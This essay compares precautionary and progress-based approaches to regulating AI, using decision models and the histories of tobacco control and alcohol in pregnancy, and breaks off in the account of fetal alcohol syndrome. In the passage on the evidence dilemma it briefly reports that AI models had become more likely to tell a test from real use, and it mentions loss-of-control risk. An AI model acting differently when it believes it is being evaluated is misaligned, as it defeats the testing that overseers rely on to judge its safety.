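# Precaution, progress and AI: what tobacco, alcohol in pregnancy and school phone bans can teach

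## Two ways to judge a new technology

According to the delayed-learning argument, governments have regulated harmful products only many years after strong evidence of harm appeared, are repeating the mistake with artificial intelligence (AI), and should act sooner this time. Supporters usually cite tobacco, and often alcohol in pregnancy, smartphones or social media. Critics argue that nervous governments have held back things that turned out to be safe, or well worth their risks, and often cite nuclear power.

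The debate over how to judge a new technology is older than AI. The precautionary principle is the rule that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious harm. People who favor a progress-based framing instead judge a technology mainly by the benefits lost from holding it back, and expect its makers, the courts and the market to fix the harms along the way.

### The argument from late regulation

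In a 2026 Financial Times column, *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, Simon Kuper argued that people take a very long time to notice the downsides of a technology that changes the world, and longer still to attempt even cautious regulation. The American scientist Eunice Newton Foote showed in 1856 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, and emissions continue. British scientists showed in the 1950s that cigarettes cause cancer, but smoking remained legal and has since killed hundreds of millions of people. Smartphones and social media have been around for two decades, and governments are only now starting to regulate them, mostly for children. Kuper expected AI to follow the same pattern. Companies fight regulation, voters encounter AI as consumers, and hardly any government outside the European Union has attempted a comprehensive law.

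As a chain of premises, the argument looks like this:

1. Societies have regulated harmful technologies long after the evidence of harm was strong.
2. Those delays did great damage that earlier rules would have prevented.
3. AI has the features that caused the delays: fast spread, companies that resist rules, and a public that does not follow the subject.
4. So governments, left to their usual habits, will regulate AI too late.
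5. Acting before the evidence is conclusive would cost less than waiting for it.
6. Therefore governments should act on AI sooner than they usually would.

Kuper predicts that governments will fail to regulate AI for safety, but he never argues that acting early would be better than waiting, and the case for early regulation depends on that. His three cases also all involve products that proved harmful, so they cannot show how often early alarms are right.

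### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle entered West German environmental policy in the mid-1970s, and by the early 2000s versions of it appeared in at least fourteen international documents, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental damage.

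This is the weak form, and it is weaker than many of its critics suppose. It removes one excuse for delay but leaves the rest of the decision open. It applies only when the damage would be serious or irreversible, and the measures must be cost-effective, so someone has to estimate their costs. The text doesn't specify who must prove what.

The strong form drops most of these limits. In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and agreed on a statement, which the Science and Environmental Health Network published in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It adds that whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public, should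 bear the burden of proof". It does not require the threat to be serious and includes no test of cost. The participants' complaint, which is nearly the same as the delayed-learning argument, was that under risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis new products get the benefit of the doubt and victims have to prove, after the damage, what caused it.

Medicine regulators already work in roughly this way. Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, call it the protective approach. A company cannot sell a new drug until it has shown regulators that the drug is safe, effective and consistently made, and the trials can take many years and cost billions. Adverse drug reactions still kill an estimated 200,000 people a year in the European Union, which is why regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Most digital products fall under the permissive approach, in which firms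 can sell a product without any authority examining it first. Larouche and Yu think neither approach suits AI.

### The innovation principle and permissionless innovation

In 2013 the European Risk Forum, an industry group, responded to the precautionary principle by proposing an innovation principle. It wrote to the presidents of the EU institutions asking that the impact on innovation be "assessed and addressed" whenever they consider a policy or rule. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* notes that the innovation principle is not anchored in law, whereas the EU treaty makes precaution the basis of environmental policy. Assessing the impact on innovation means counting a cost, which the Rio wording already requires. Addressing it could mean removing it, in which case innovation would always take priority over precaution.

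A bolder version is called permissionless innovation. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) describes it as a default under which people may generally experiment with new technologies and business models, and an innovation is "innocent until proven guilty". Thierer argues that engineers find many faults only by putting a product to use, so a rule that forbids use until the faults are found keeps engineers from finding them. He would rather rely on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law after the fact. He also wants critics to prove a risk with an analysis that weighs benefits as well as costs, which reverses the Wingspread burden of proof.

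Thierer does make exceptions. He thinks the strictest controls should apply where harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and he puts autonomous weapons in this category. Taken literally, the "or" means that a catastrophic harm qualifies even if it is improbable, so someone who thinks advanced AI might cause a catastrophe could accept his test and arrive at the opposite policy. If a harm must also be highly probable, almost none of the worst harms people fear from AI would qualify.

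The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2019), an American think tank, took a harder line, objecting to AI policies "too focused on preventing hypothetical worst-case scenarios". Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir reply in Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* that permissionless innovation treats government regulation as the enemy, and they point to social and democratic harms that lightly regulated AI has already caused.

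### Risks on every side

In the best-known objection to strong precaution, *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argues that the precautionary principle, taken literally, "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because every choice creates some risk. For example, slow drug approval protects patients from bad medicines but also withholds good ones from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power pushes a country towards coal.

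Limits on arsenic in American drinking water illustrate the problem. On a worst-case estimate, the old limit of 50 parts per billion allowed more than 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year. But the spending may itself cause deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy, and one careful study estimated one death for every $15 million of regulatory cost. At that rate, $200 million a year would cause about 13 deaths. That is far fewer than the 100 deaths in the worst case, but more than the six lives the stricter limit might save. Sunstein himself notes that researchers dispute the link between regulatory costs and deaths.

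The objection succeeds against strong precaution but not against the weak form, which Sunstein calls "unobjectionable and important". The delayed-learning argument requires only the weak form. Sunstein also grants that officials may neglect slow and distant risks, and that precaution can correct for this. His point that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind does bear on the argument, though, because a cigarette comes to mind far more easily than a useful drug that a careful regulator kept off the market.

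What the weak principle lacks is any measure of how much evidence is enough.

### False alarms and misses

A regulator acting under uncertainty can restrict a technology that turns out to be harmless or worth its harms (a false alarm), or leave a seriously harmful one unrestricted (a miss). Let p be the chance that the technology is seriously harmful, H the harm it would do while the regulator waits, and B the benefit people would lose in a false alarm.

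| | Seriously harmful (chance p) | Harmless or worth its harms (chance 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | no loss | false alarm: lose B |
| Allow for now | miss: suffer H | no loss |

The average loss is p × H if the regulator allows the technology and (1 − p) × B if the regulator restricts it. The regulator should therefore restrict it if p × H is greater.

If p = 0.2 and H = 100, allowing the technology has an expected loss of 20. If B is 10, restricting it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the regulator should restrict it, even though it is four times as likely to be harmless as harmful. If B is 40, the expected loss from restricting is 32, so the regulator should allow it, despite a one-in-five chance of serious harm. The two losses are equal at B = 25. Two people who agree about the science can therefore want opposite policies if they value the benefits differently.

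H also depends on how long governments take to act. Suppose a harmful technology does 5 units of damage a year. If governments take twenty years to act, H is 100. If they take four, H is 20, the expected harm from allowing the technology falls to 4, and the regulator should allow it even with B = 10. Past delays matter to the argument because they are evidence about how long a miss lasts.

False alarms can last too. Thierer cites a 2017 survey in which the consultancy Deloitte found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated. An old rule may still be a good one, but the figure suggests that agencies seldom go back to check.

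B depends on the kind of restriction. The OECD imagines a regulator with modern climate science who has to approve the first steam engine. A ban might have spared the climate, but it would also have kept the world in general scarcity. The regulator could instead have chosen small pilots or a licence with regular reviews. If a light measure has a B of only 2 and would avert a harm of 100, it is worth taking at any p above about 2 percent. Light measures often avert only part of the harm, and H should then count only that part.

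Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, builds a fuller model from the same two losses to show that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. The model comes from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. A regulator sees a score from a study. Harmful technologies tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so the regulator has to choose a cutoff and restrict technologies that score above it. In the notation used here, the best cutoff is the score that a harmful technology is (1 − p)B ÷ pH times as likely to produce as a harmless one.

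With B = 10, that ratio is 0.4, so the regulator should restrict the technology unless the study favours safety by a factor of at least 2.5. With B = 40, the ratio is 1.6, so the regulator should allow the technology unless the study favours harm by a factor of at least 1.6. If the study carries no information, the model reduces to the simple rule above.

When the ratio is close to zero or very large, hardly any study result could change the decision, so the regulator should act at once. Restricting the technology when the ratio is close to zero is weak precaution, and allowing it when the ratio is very large is the weak innovation principle. In between, the best policy is to wait and monitor.

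The quality of the science matters as much as the costs. The table below applies Kaivanto's formula to the numbers from the worked example, assuming the scores follow bell curves. "Poor evidence" means the average scores of harmful and harmless technologies are one standard deviation apart, and "good evidence" means they are three apart.

| | Harmful technologies restricted | Harmless technologies restricted |
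|---|---|---|
| Poor evidence, B = 10 | 92% | 66% |
| Poor evidence, B = 40 | 51% | 17% |
| Good evidence, B = 10 | 96% | 12% |
| Good evidence, B = 40 | 91% | 5% |

With good evidence the two regulators mostly agree, although they still differ about what a false alarm costs.

Kaivanto acknowledges limits to the reconciliation. It works only if the costs of both errors are finite. Anyone who treats one error as infinitely costly will reach the same answer whatever the evidence. The strongest form of precaution does this, and in Kaivanto's reading ITIF does it for the opposite error. Interest groups will also contest every number, and general-purpose AI models have so many possible uses that nobody can list the costs of a wrong decision about them.

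### Early ignorance, late control

Regulators make decisions about a technology over decades, not just once, and their position changes. In 1980 the British writer on technology David Collingridge described why this makes a technology's harms hard to avoid. Early on, people can change the technology but know too little about its harms. Later they know enough, but by then, in the words of *Social Control of Technological Risks*, "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" have an interest in keeping it as it is.

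Collingridge's remedy was to favour technologies that stay easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, discuss his work in connection with making innovators accountable. Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, believe that the EU's AI Act escapes the dilemma because it comes early enough to prevent harm and stays flexible enough to sustain innovation. This is still a hope, and it will come true only if legislators revise the rules as they learn.

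The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a related problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to risks if they wait for conclusive data.

Collingridge assumed that knowledge about a technology comes late. With AI, it may come only after people have stopped using the system it concerns. The OECD reports that the European Environment Agency anticipated this problem in 2013, noting that by the time researchers have clear evidence of harm, the makers have modified the technology and can again claim that it is safe. Testing before release helps less than one would hope. Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, found that test results do not reliably predict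 real-world risk, and that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use.

The dilemma differs between present AI harms and existential risk. Present harms, such as dependence, bad advice or lost learning, are those researchers have already documented in people who use AI systems or are subject to them. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bengio and colleagues discuss both. They report that companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show more loneliness and less social engagement. They judge that the systems of 2025 were not capable of causing loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The evidence about that risk comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. *Confronting Catastrophic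 Risk* (2025) extends the precautionary principle in international law to existential risk. In the terms of the worked example, people who argue about companion apps mostly dispute the size of H, which they can measure. People who argue about extinction mostly dispute p, and H is so large that even a small p can decide the result. The cigarette comparison fits companion apps much better than extinction, because a society has to survive a harm to learn from it.

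### Five dates

Whether past delays were as long as Kuper implies depends on which start and end dates are used. The cases can be compared using five dates: the first strong evidence of harm, agreement among experts, the first official warning, the first binding rule, and the first measured fall in the harm. The delay is the time from the first strong evidence to the first binding rule.

The gaps between the dates have different causes. If experts took decades to agree, the science may have been hard, or an industry may have deliberately made settled evidence look unsettled. If experts agreed but legislators did nothing, the problem was political, and more research would not have helped. If harm took a long time to fall after the rule, the rule may have been weak, or the disease may take decades to appear.

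The first date is the hardest to fix, and hindsight leads people to set it too early. Foote's 1856 experiment showed how carbon dioxide could warm the planet. It was not evidence that emissions were already doing damage, and counting the delay from 1856 makes it much longer than counting from when scientists had measured the warming. With a false alarm, officials issue a warning and perhaps a binding rule, but experts never come to agree that the thing was seriously harmful, and there is no fall in harm to measure.

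## Tobacco, from the first studies to generational bans

Tobacco fits the delayed-learning argument well. Researchers in two countries had strong evidence by 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer. But American cigarette packs carried no warning until 1966, and the United Kingdom did not pass a law to phase out sales by birth year until 2026.

### How researchers found the harm

Lung cancer was a rare disease in 1900. In England and Wales, recorded deaths from it rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, far faster than the population grew. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis. Others suspected car fumes, dust from tarred roads, or tobacco. German researchers had compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients and healthy people in 1939 and 1943. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, English-speaking scientists rarely cited this work until much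 later, partly because of the war. The samples were also small, with 86 patients and 86 healthy men in the 1939 study.

Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, reported a much larger comparison. Richard Doll, a doctor, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, used a case-control design, which compares the past lives of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Twenty London hospitals notified them of cancer patients, and from April 1948 to October 1949 almoners (hospital social workers) interviewed those patients about their smoking. For each lung cancer patient, the almoners also interviewed a patient without cancer of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital. Anyone who had ever smoked a cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker.

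| Men | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| With lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| Without cancer (controls) | 622 | 27 |

The two rows look alike because almost every man of that generation smoked, but the last column shows the difference. Among the men with lung cancer, the odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2, or about 324 to 1. Among the controls they were 622 to 27, or about 23 to 1. Dividing 324 by 23 gives an odds ratio of about 14.

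Doll and Hill could not calculate the risk of cancer directly from the table, because they had chosen how many patients with and without cancer to interview. But the odds ratio for smoking between patients with and without cancer is the same as the odds ratio for cancer between smokers and non-smokers. When a disease is rare, odds and risks are nearly equal, so the result means that a man who smoked was roughly 14 times as likely to get lung cancer as a man who did not.

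The ratio is imprecise because only two of the 649 patients were non-smokers. If there had been four, it would have been 7. The usual formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to about 59. Even the low end means a tripling of risk, and Doll and Hill put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at less than one in a million.

Doll and Hill also checked for bias. The almoners knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer, and might have pressed them harder about smoking. But 209 of those patients turned out not to have it, and their recorded smoking matched that of the other patients without the disease. The risk also rose with the amount smoked. Doll and Hill could not explain why inhaling did not seem to increase the risk, but they still concluded that smoking was "a factor, and an important factor", in lung cancer. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported a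 similar result the same year from a study of 605 male patients in the United States.

Patients can misremember, though, and people in hospital are not typical of the public. In 1951 Doll and Hill therefore wrote to Britain's doctors to ask how much they smoked, then recorded which of them died. They chose doctors partly because doctors must stay on the medical register to practise, which makes them easy to trace. Usable answers came from 34,439 men, and by 1954 the deaths had confirmed the link. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) followed the same men until 2001. Those born between 1900 and 1930 who kept smoking cigarettes died about ten years younger than lifelong non-smokers. Men who stopped at 60 regained about three of those years, and men who stopped at 30 regained almost all of them.

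### Fisher's objection and the reply

The most eminent sceptic was R. A. Fisher, who had invented many of the methods statisticians use. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, Fisher (1957) accepted that smoking and lung cancer were associated but denied that this proved anything about cause. He offered two other explanations. Early, undetected cancer might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke, or some people might carry genes that made them more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer.

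In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), Fisher looked for evidence by comparing the smoking habits of German twins. Habits were distinctly different in 24 percent of identical pairs, who share all their genes, and in 51 percent of fraternal pairs. He concluded that genes influence smoking, and the data did suggest this. He also used Doll and Hill's odd result about inhaling against them.

Jerome Cornfield and five other American scientists replied in 1959. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, describes how they dealt with the hidden cause, which they called X. They asked how strong X would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless, and X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. If a share a of smokers and a share b of non-smokers have X, then smokers will appear to run this multiple of the non-smokers' risk:

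(1 + a(r − 1)) ÷ (1 + b(r − 1))

The result can never exceed a ÷ b, however large r is. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so X would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the difference. Even a trait that multiplied the risk by 100, present in 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers, would produce a ratio of only about 8. For heavy smokers the observed ratio was about 60, so at most one non-smoker in 60 could have X. Nobody could name such a trait. Fisher's twins showed that genes have some effect on smoking, but not that any gene is nine times as common in smokers.

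Genes also change far too slowly to explain a fifteenfold rise in deaths within 25 years, and according to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, this was the evidence that defeated Fisher's theory in the 1950s. Fisher had answered that the rise might have a separate cause, since lung cancer was growing faster in men while smoking was growing faster in women. But women's lung cancer deaths came later because, as Doll and Hill had already pointed out, most women then old enough to get the disease had never smoked or had only recently started.

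The cleanest test of the genetic theory took decades because it requires identical twins of whom only one smokes. Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues (2017), in *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking*, analysed twins from four Nordic registers. In identical pairs where only one twin had smoked, that twin developed lung cancer at 5.4 times the rate of the other (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 14.0).

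*How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) reports that the historian Robert Proctor suspects Fisher was naive rather than deliberately misleading, and adds that Fisher's conservative politics may have played a part. Fisher's letters read as if he believed what he wrote. But in them he wanted every other explanation ruled out before anyone acted, which regulators can rarely do.

### How the companies answered

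In December 1953 the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette manufacturers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December, while Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to the 14th. The dates may differ because the executives met on the 14th and saw the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton the next day, according to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*. Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* notes that the firm already worked for the steel, oil and aircraft industries.

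John Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, advised the companies to fund science rather than attack it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. An industry that sponsored research would look responsible, and its call for more research would imply that the existing studies were not good enough. On 4 January 1954 the companies ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to fund research into smoking and health and said they "always have and always will cooperate closely" with those responsible for protecting public health, a line quoted in PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*. The new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran, was to distribute the money.

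This is manufactured doubt, an industry's deliberate effort to make settled evidence of harm look unsettled. It is hard to answer because "we need more research" is almost always true. Cornfield and his co-authors had objected to this tactic, arguing that scientists have never had to wait for the last piece of evidence before judging the evidence they already have.

The companies' own files, which whistleblowers and lawsuits made public from the 1990s, prove that the effort was deliberate. The best-known is "Smoking and Health Proposal", a 1969 paper from the American manufacturer Brown & Williamson, written five years after the Surgeon General's committee published its report. Its unknown author wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind and to establish a controversy.

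According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, tobacco companies promoted voluntary agreements with governments on marketing and pack labels to head off binding rules, knowing that the agreements did not work. A 1989 planning document from a British-based company concerns this method. Other industries have learned from the tobacco companies. *The science of spin* lists makers of asbestos, opioids and the insecticide DDT, and the American National Football League on brain injuries.

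### From the label to the generational ban

On 11 January 1964 Surgeon General Luther Terry released the Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health*, for which an outside committee had reviewed thousands of papers. The committee found that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men and called for "appropriate remedial action", without saying what that should be. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, was ready with a proposal to make every pack and advertisement state that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases.

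Congress overrode the commission with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required a milder warning on packs from January 1966: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". (Congress took a similar approach to alcoholic drinks in 1988.) The word "may" understated the conclusion of the government's own committee. The law required no warning in advertisements and prevented anyone from requiring one for more than three years. It also barred states and cities from requiring any other health statement on packs. The companies had accepted a weak national rule, and it protected them from stronger state rules.

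That protection grew in 1970, when Congress passed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act. The act strengthened the warning to say that smoking "is dangerous" and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. In exchange, it barred states from regulating cigarette advertising or promotion on health grounds. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that this clause also blocked lawsuits in which smokers argued that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, but smokers could still sue for fraud. Congress did not loosen the bar on state advertising rules until 2009.

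Even the broadcast ban had a drawback. From 1967, stations that ran cigarette commercials also had to give airtime to anti-smoking messages, and cigarette consumption per person fell. Once the commercials stopped, most of the free messages stopped too, and consumption rose again for a few years.

Federal law left states and cities free to set taxes and decide where people could smoke, so campaigners turned to those measures. Minnesota restricted smoking in most indoor public places in 1975, and California extended its workplace ban to bars in 1998. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces nationwide, including pubs, in 2004, and England followed in 2007. The Swiss canton of Bern did not follow until July 2009, almost 50 years after Cornfield's reply to Fisher, as Zwahlen remarked.

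The courts took about as long. Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, and for four decades the companies paid no damages. Then the states sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. In the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, and dissolve three industry bodies, including the successor of the 1954 research committee. The progress-based framing relies on lawsuits to correct harmful products after the fact. Lawsuits did eventually work against tobacco, but only after states sued, 48 years after the evidence appeared.

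In 2003 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which commits governments to advertising limits, large pack warnings and smoke-free indoor places. Article 5.3, unusual in international law, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. By July 2012 the treaty had 176 parties, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*. The United States had signed but not ratified it.

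In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major American tobacco companies had broken racketeering law, which Congress wrote to fight organised crime. She found that they had deceived the public for decades and were likely to continue, and she forbade them to recreate their dissolved research bodies, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* explains. An appeals court had already ruled that she could not take their past profits, but she did order them to publish corrections. These began to appear in newspapers in November 2017, after eleven years of appeals.

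The newest kind of rule targets people who have not started smoking. The UK's Tobacco and Vapes Act received royal assent in April 2026, according to *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent* (Partridge, 2026). From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*. In 2040, for example, a shop will be able to sell cigarettes to a 32-year-old but not to a 30-year-old. Adults who smoke now can still buy them. New Zealand passed a similar law in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before the sales ban took effect.

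### What the rules achieved and what the delay cost

Smoking has fallen sharply in Britain and the United States. In Britain, 80 percent of men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30 percent by 2005 (Kinlen 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). Official estimates put the smoking rate for all UK adults at 9.8 percent in 2025 (Clearing the Air, *UK smoking falls below one in 10*). In the United States, the adult rate fell from 43 percent in 1965 to 18 percent about fifty years later (Hall and Doran 2016, *How Much Can the USA Reduce Health Care Costs by Reducing Smoking?*). Smoking and second-hand smoke still killed more than 480,000 Americans a year.

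It is harder to tell how much of this is due to rules, since some people would have stopped anyway. In *Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths* (2014), Theodore Holford and colleagues used national surveys to reconstruct how much each American generation smoked, then modelled how much it would have smoked without tobacco control. They estimated that smoking killed 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012, and that 8.0 million more would have died early without tobacco control. Under other plausible assumptions about how much people would have smoked, the estimate of deaths avoided ranged from 7.4 to 8.3 million. People who avoided an early death gained almost 20 years of life on average.

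"Tobacco control" here includes the 1964 report and everything that followed from it, so the 8 million cannot be credited to laws alone. Holford and colleagues attributed about 30 percent of the gain in life expectancy at age 40 since 1964 to tobacco control. Other models attribute less to it. Van Meijgaard and Fielding (2012), in *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates*, put its share of the total gain since 1960 at no more than 14 percent. The two measures differ, but not by enough to explain the whole gap.

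None of these figures counts the deaths from delay, and neither does Kuper's "hundreds of millions", which covers everyone smoking has killed. A rough estimate is possible for the United States. Tobacco control averted 11 percent of expected smoking deaths in its first decade and 48 percent in 2004–2012, according to the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago*. The share rose by a little over 9 percentage points per decade. If tobacco control had started ten years earlier and followed the same path, it would have averted about another 9 percent of the 25.7 million deaths expected between 1964 and 2012, or some 2.4 million.

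The assumption probably overstates the benefits of early action. In 1954 the evidence was thinner and the public more attached to smoking, so a campaign might have worked more slowly. Still, a delay that caused even half as many deaths would be among the worst regulatory failures on record.

Holford's percentages also show how slowly the benefits of any rule arrive. *US Tobacco 21 Policies and Potential Mortality Reductions by State* (Tam, Crippen and colleagues, 2024) estimated that laws raising the American smoking age to 21 could avert up to 526,000 premature deaths by 2100.

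### Why it took so long

Part of the delay arose because lung cancer appears decades after a person starts smoking, and the first generation to smoke cigarettes heavily from youth did not reach old age until late in the century. Among the British doctors in their seventies and eighties, smokers in the 1950s died at 1.16 times the rate of non-smokers, so a cautious official in 1955 who looked only at old people's death rates would have seen a modest harm. In the 1990s, smokers of the same age died at 2.83 times the rate of non-smokers. Doll and colleagues wrote that even in the 1980s scientists greatly underestimated the full effect of smoking.

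But officials had better evidence than that. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* recounts that in 1957 a study group drawn from the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and two government institutes concluded that the evidence established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt". Surgeon General Leroy Burney said the same year that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause. Burney (1959) repeated the point in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, citing lung cancer death rates of 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. After that, the chance that cigarettes were seriously harmful, the p of the earlier worked example, was close to 1. A warning label costs so little that it would have been worth printing at a far lower p, so it was already justified in the early 1950s.

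Habit explains some of the inaction. Most of the men who would have written the rules smoked, and so did most of their voters. Only 17 percent of the British doctors in Doll and Hill's survey were lifelong non-smokers. Cornfield and his co-authors suspected that scientists would have considered the same findings beyond dispute if they had been about a new product without a large and persuasive industry behind it.

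Tax revenue is a popular explanation, but probably a weaker one. Around 1950 tobacco duty supplied more than a tenth of the British government's income, while the American federal government depended on it far less. Yet both countries acted in 1965, when Britain took cigarette advertisements off television and the United States passed its label law. The tax also had an unintended benefit. Doll and Hill noted that a steep increase in 1947 led many people to cut down sharply, although they often went back to their old habits within months.

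The remaining factor is the industry's campaign to manufacture doubt, for which the evidence of intent is much better than the evidence of effect. The campaign began more than three years before the 1957 study group reached its conclusion, so it did not stop scientists from agreeing. It worked on smokers, who wanted reassurance, and on legislators, who could say that the experts were divided. But it overlapped with ordinary lobbying by companies and members of Congress from tobacco-growing states, which would have happened anyway, and nobody has convincingly separated the effects of the two. The timing suggests that the industry did more to weaken the rules than to postpone the first one. The label law, the protection from state rules and most of the years in which lawsuits against the industry failed all came after the official finding was published in 1964.

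### Tobacco's five dates

| | United States | Years after 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| First strong evidence | 1950: Doll and Hill in London, Wynder and Graham in the US | 0 |
| Expert agreement | 1957: study group's verdict | 7 |
| First official warning | 1957: Burney's first statement | 7 |
| First binding rule | 1965: label law, in force from 1966 | 15 |
| First measured fall in harm | about 1991: men's death rate from lung cancer begins to fall | 41 |

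The delay was 15 years. Counting from the German study of 1939 would make it 26, but Doll and Hill knew of that study and thought it too small to be conclusive.

The date of expert agreement is more open to dispute, but 1957 fits the record better than 1964. The 1964 committee had more data than the 1957 study group but reached the same conclusion about lung cancer, and no major study in between had contradicted it. Many accounts use the later date, among them *Surveillance for Cancers Associated with Tobacco Use*, which credits the 1964 report with first classing the link as causal. That date would mean that scientists took fourteen years to agree and Congress took one to act, which would put the blame for the delay on the difficulty of the science rather than on politicians.

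The last gap, between the label law and a fall in deaths, was the longest. Men's lung cancer deaths in the United States kept rising for about 25 years after the law, because the men dying had started smoking decades before it. In Britain, where men had taken up cigarettes earlier and doctors were among the first to quit, men's lung cancer death rate began to fall in the 1970s.

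## Alcohol in pregnancy

Alcohol passes from a pregnant woman's blood through the placenta and can damage the developing child. Modern medicine recognised the danger only around 1973, when researchers in Seattle studied the children of severe alcoholics. Within eight years the US government was advising every pregnant woman not to drink at all, which went well beyond what researchers had shown.

### How doctors recognised the syndrome

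An 1834 report to the British House of Commons described some infants of alcoholic mothers as having "a starved, shrivelled and imperfect look", according to *Alcohol Abuse in Pregnant Women*. In 1899 a study of women in a Liverpool prison found more miscarriages and stillbirths among chronic alcoholics. Doctors seem to have lost interest after that. Aase (1994), in *Clinical Recognition of FAS*, recalled that until the 1970s people generally minimised or dismissed the danger.

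Obstetricians treated premature labour with intravenous alcohol. They gave it late in pregnancy, after the baby's organs had formed, and it apparently did little harm. In *Diagnosing Moral Disorder*, the sociologist Elizabeth Armstrong (1998) found about a hundred English-language articles on alcohol and pregnancy from 1966 to 1972, most of them about this treatment.

In 1968 the French paediatrician Paul Lemoine and his colleagues described 127 children of alcoholic parents. Many had stunted growth, low intelligence and similar facial features. But Lemoine published the work in a regional French-language journal, and English-speaking doctors overlooked it, as they had overlooked the German studies of smoking.

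In June 1973 Kenneth Jones, David Smith and two colleagues at the University of Washington in Seattle described eight unrelated children in the *Lancet*. All had small heads, poor growth, delayed development and narrow eye openings or similar facial features. Their mothers had been alcoholics for more than nine years on average, and over half had suffered delirium tremens, the dangerous confusion that can follow when a heavy drinker stops. In November Jones and Smith added three more children and named the condition fetal alcohol syndrome. For their third paper, in 1974, the team searched the records of about 55,000 pregnancies and found 23 alcoholic mothers. Seventeen percent of these mothers' babies died around the time of birth, and 44 percent of the survivors had some degree of mental disability.

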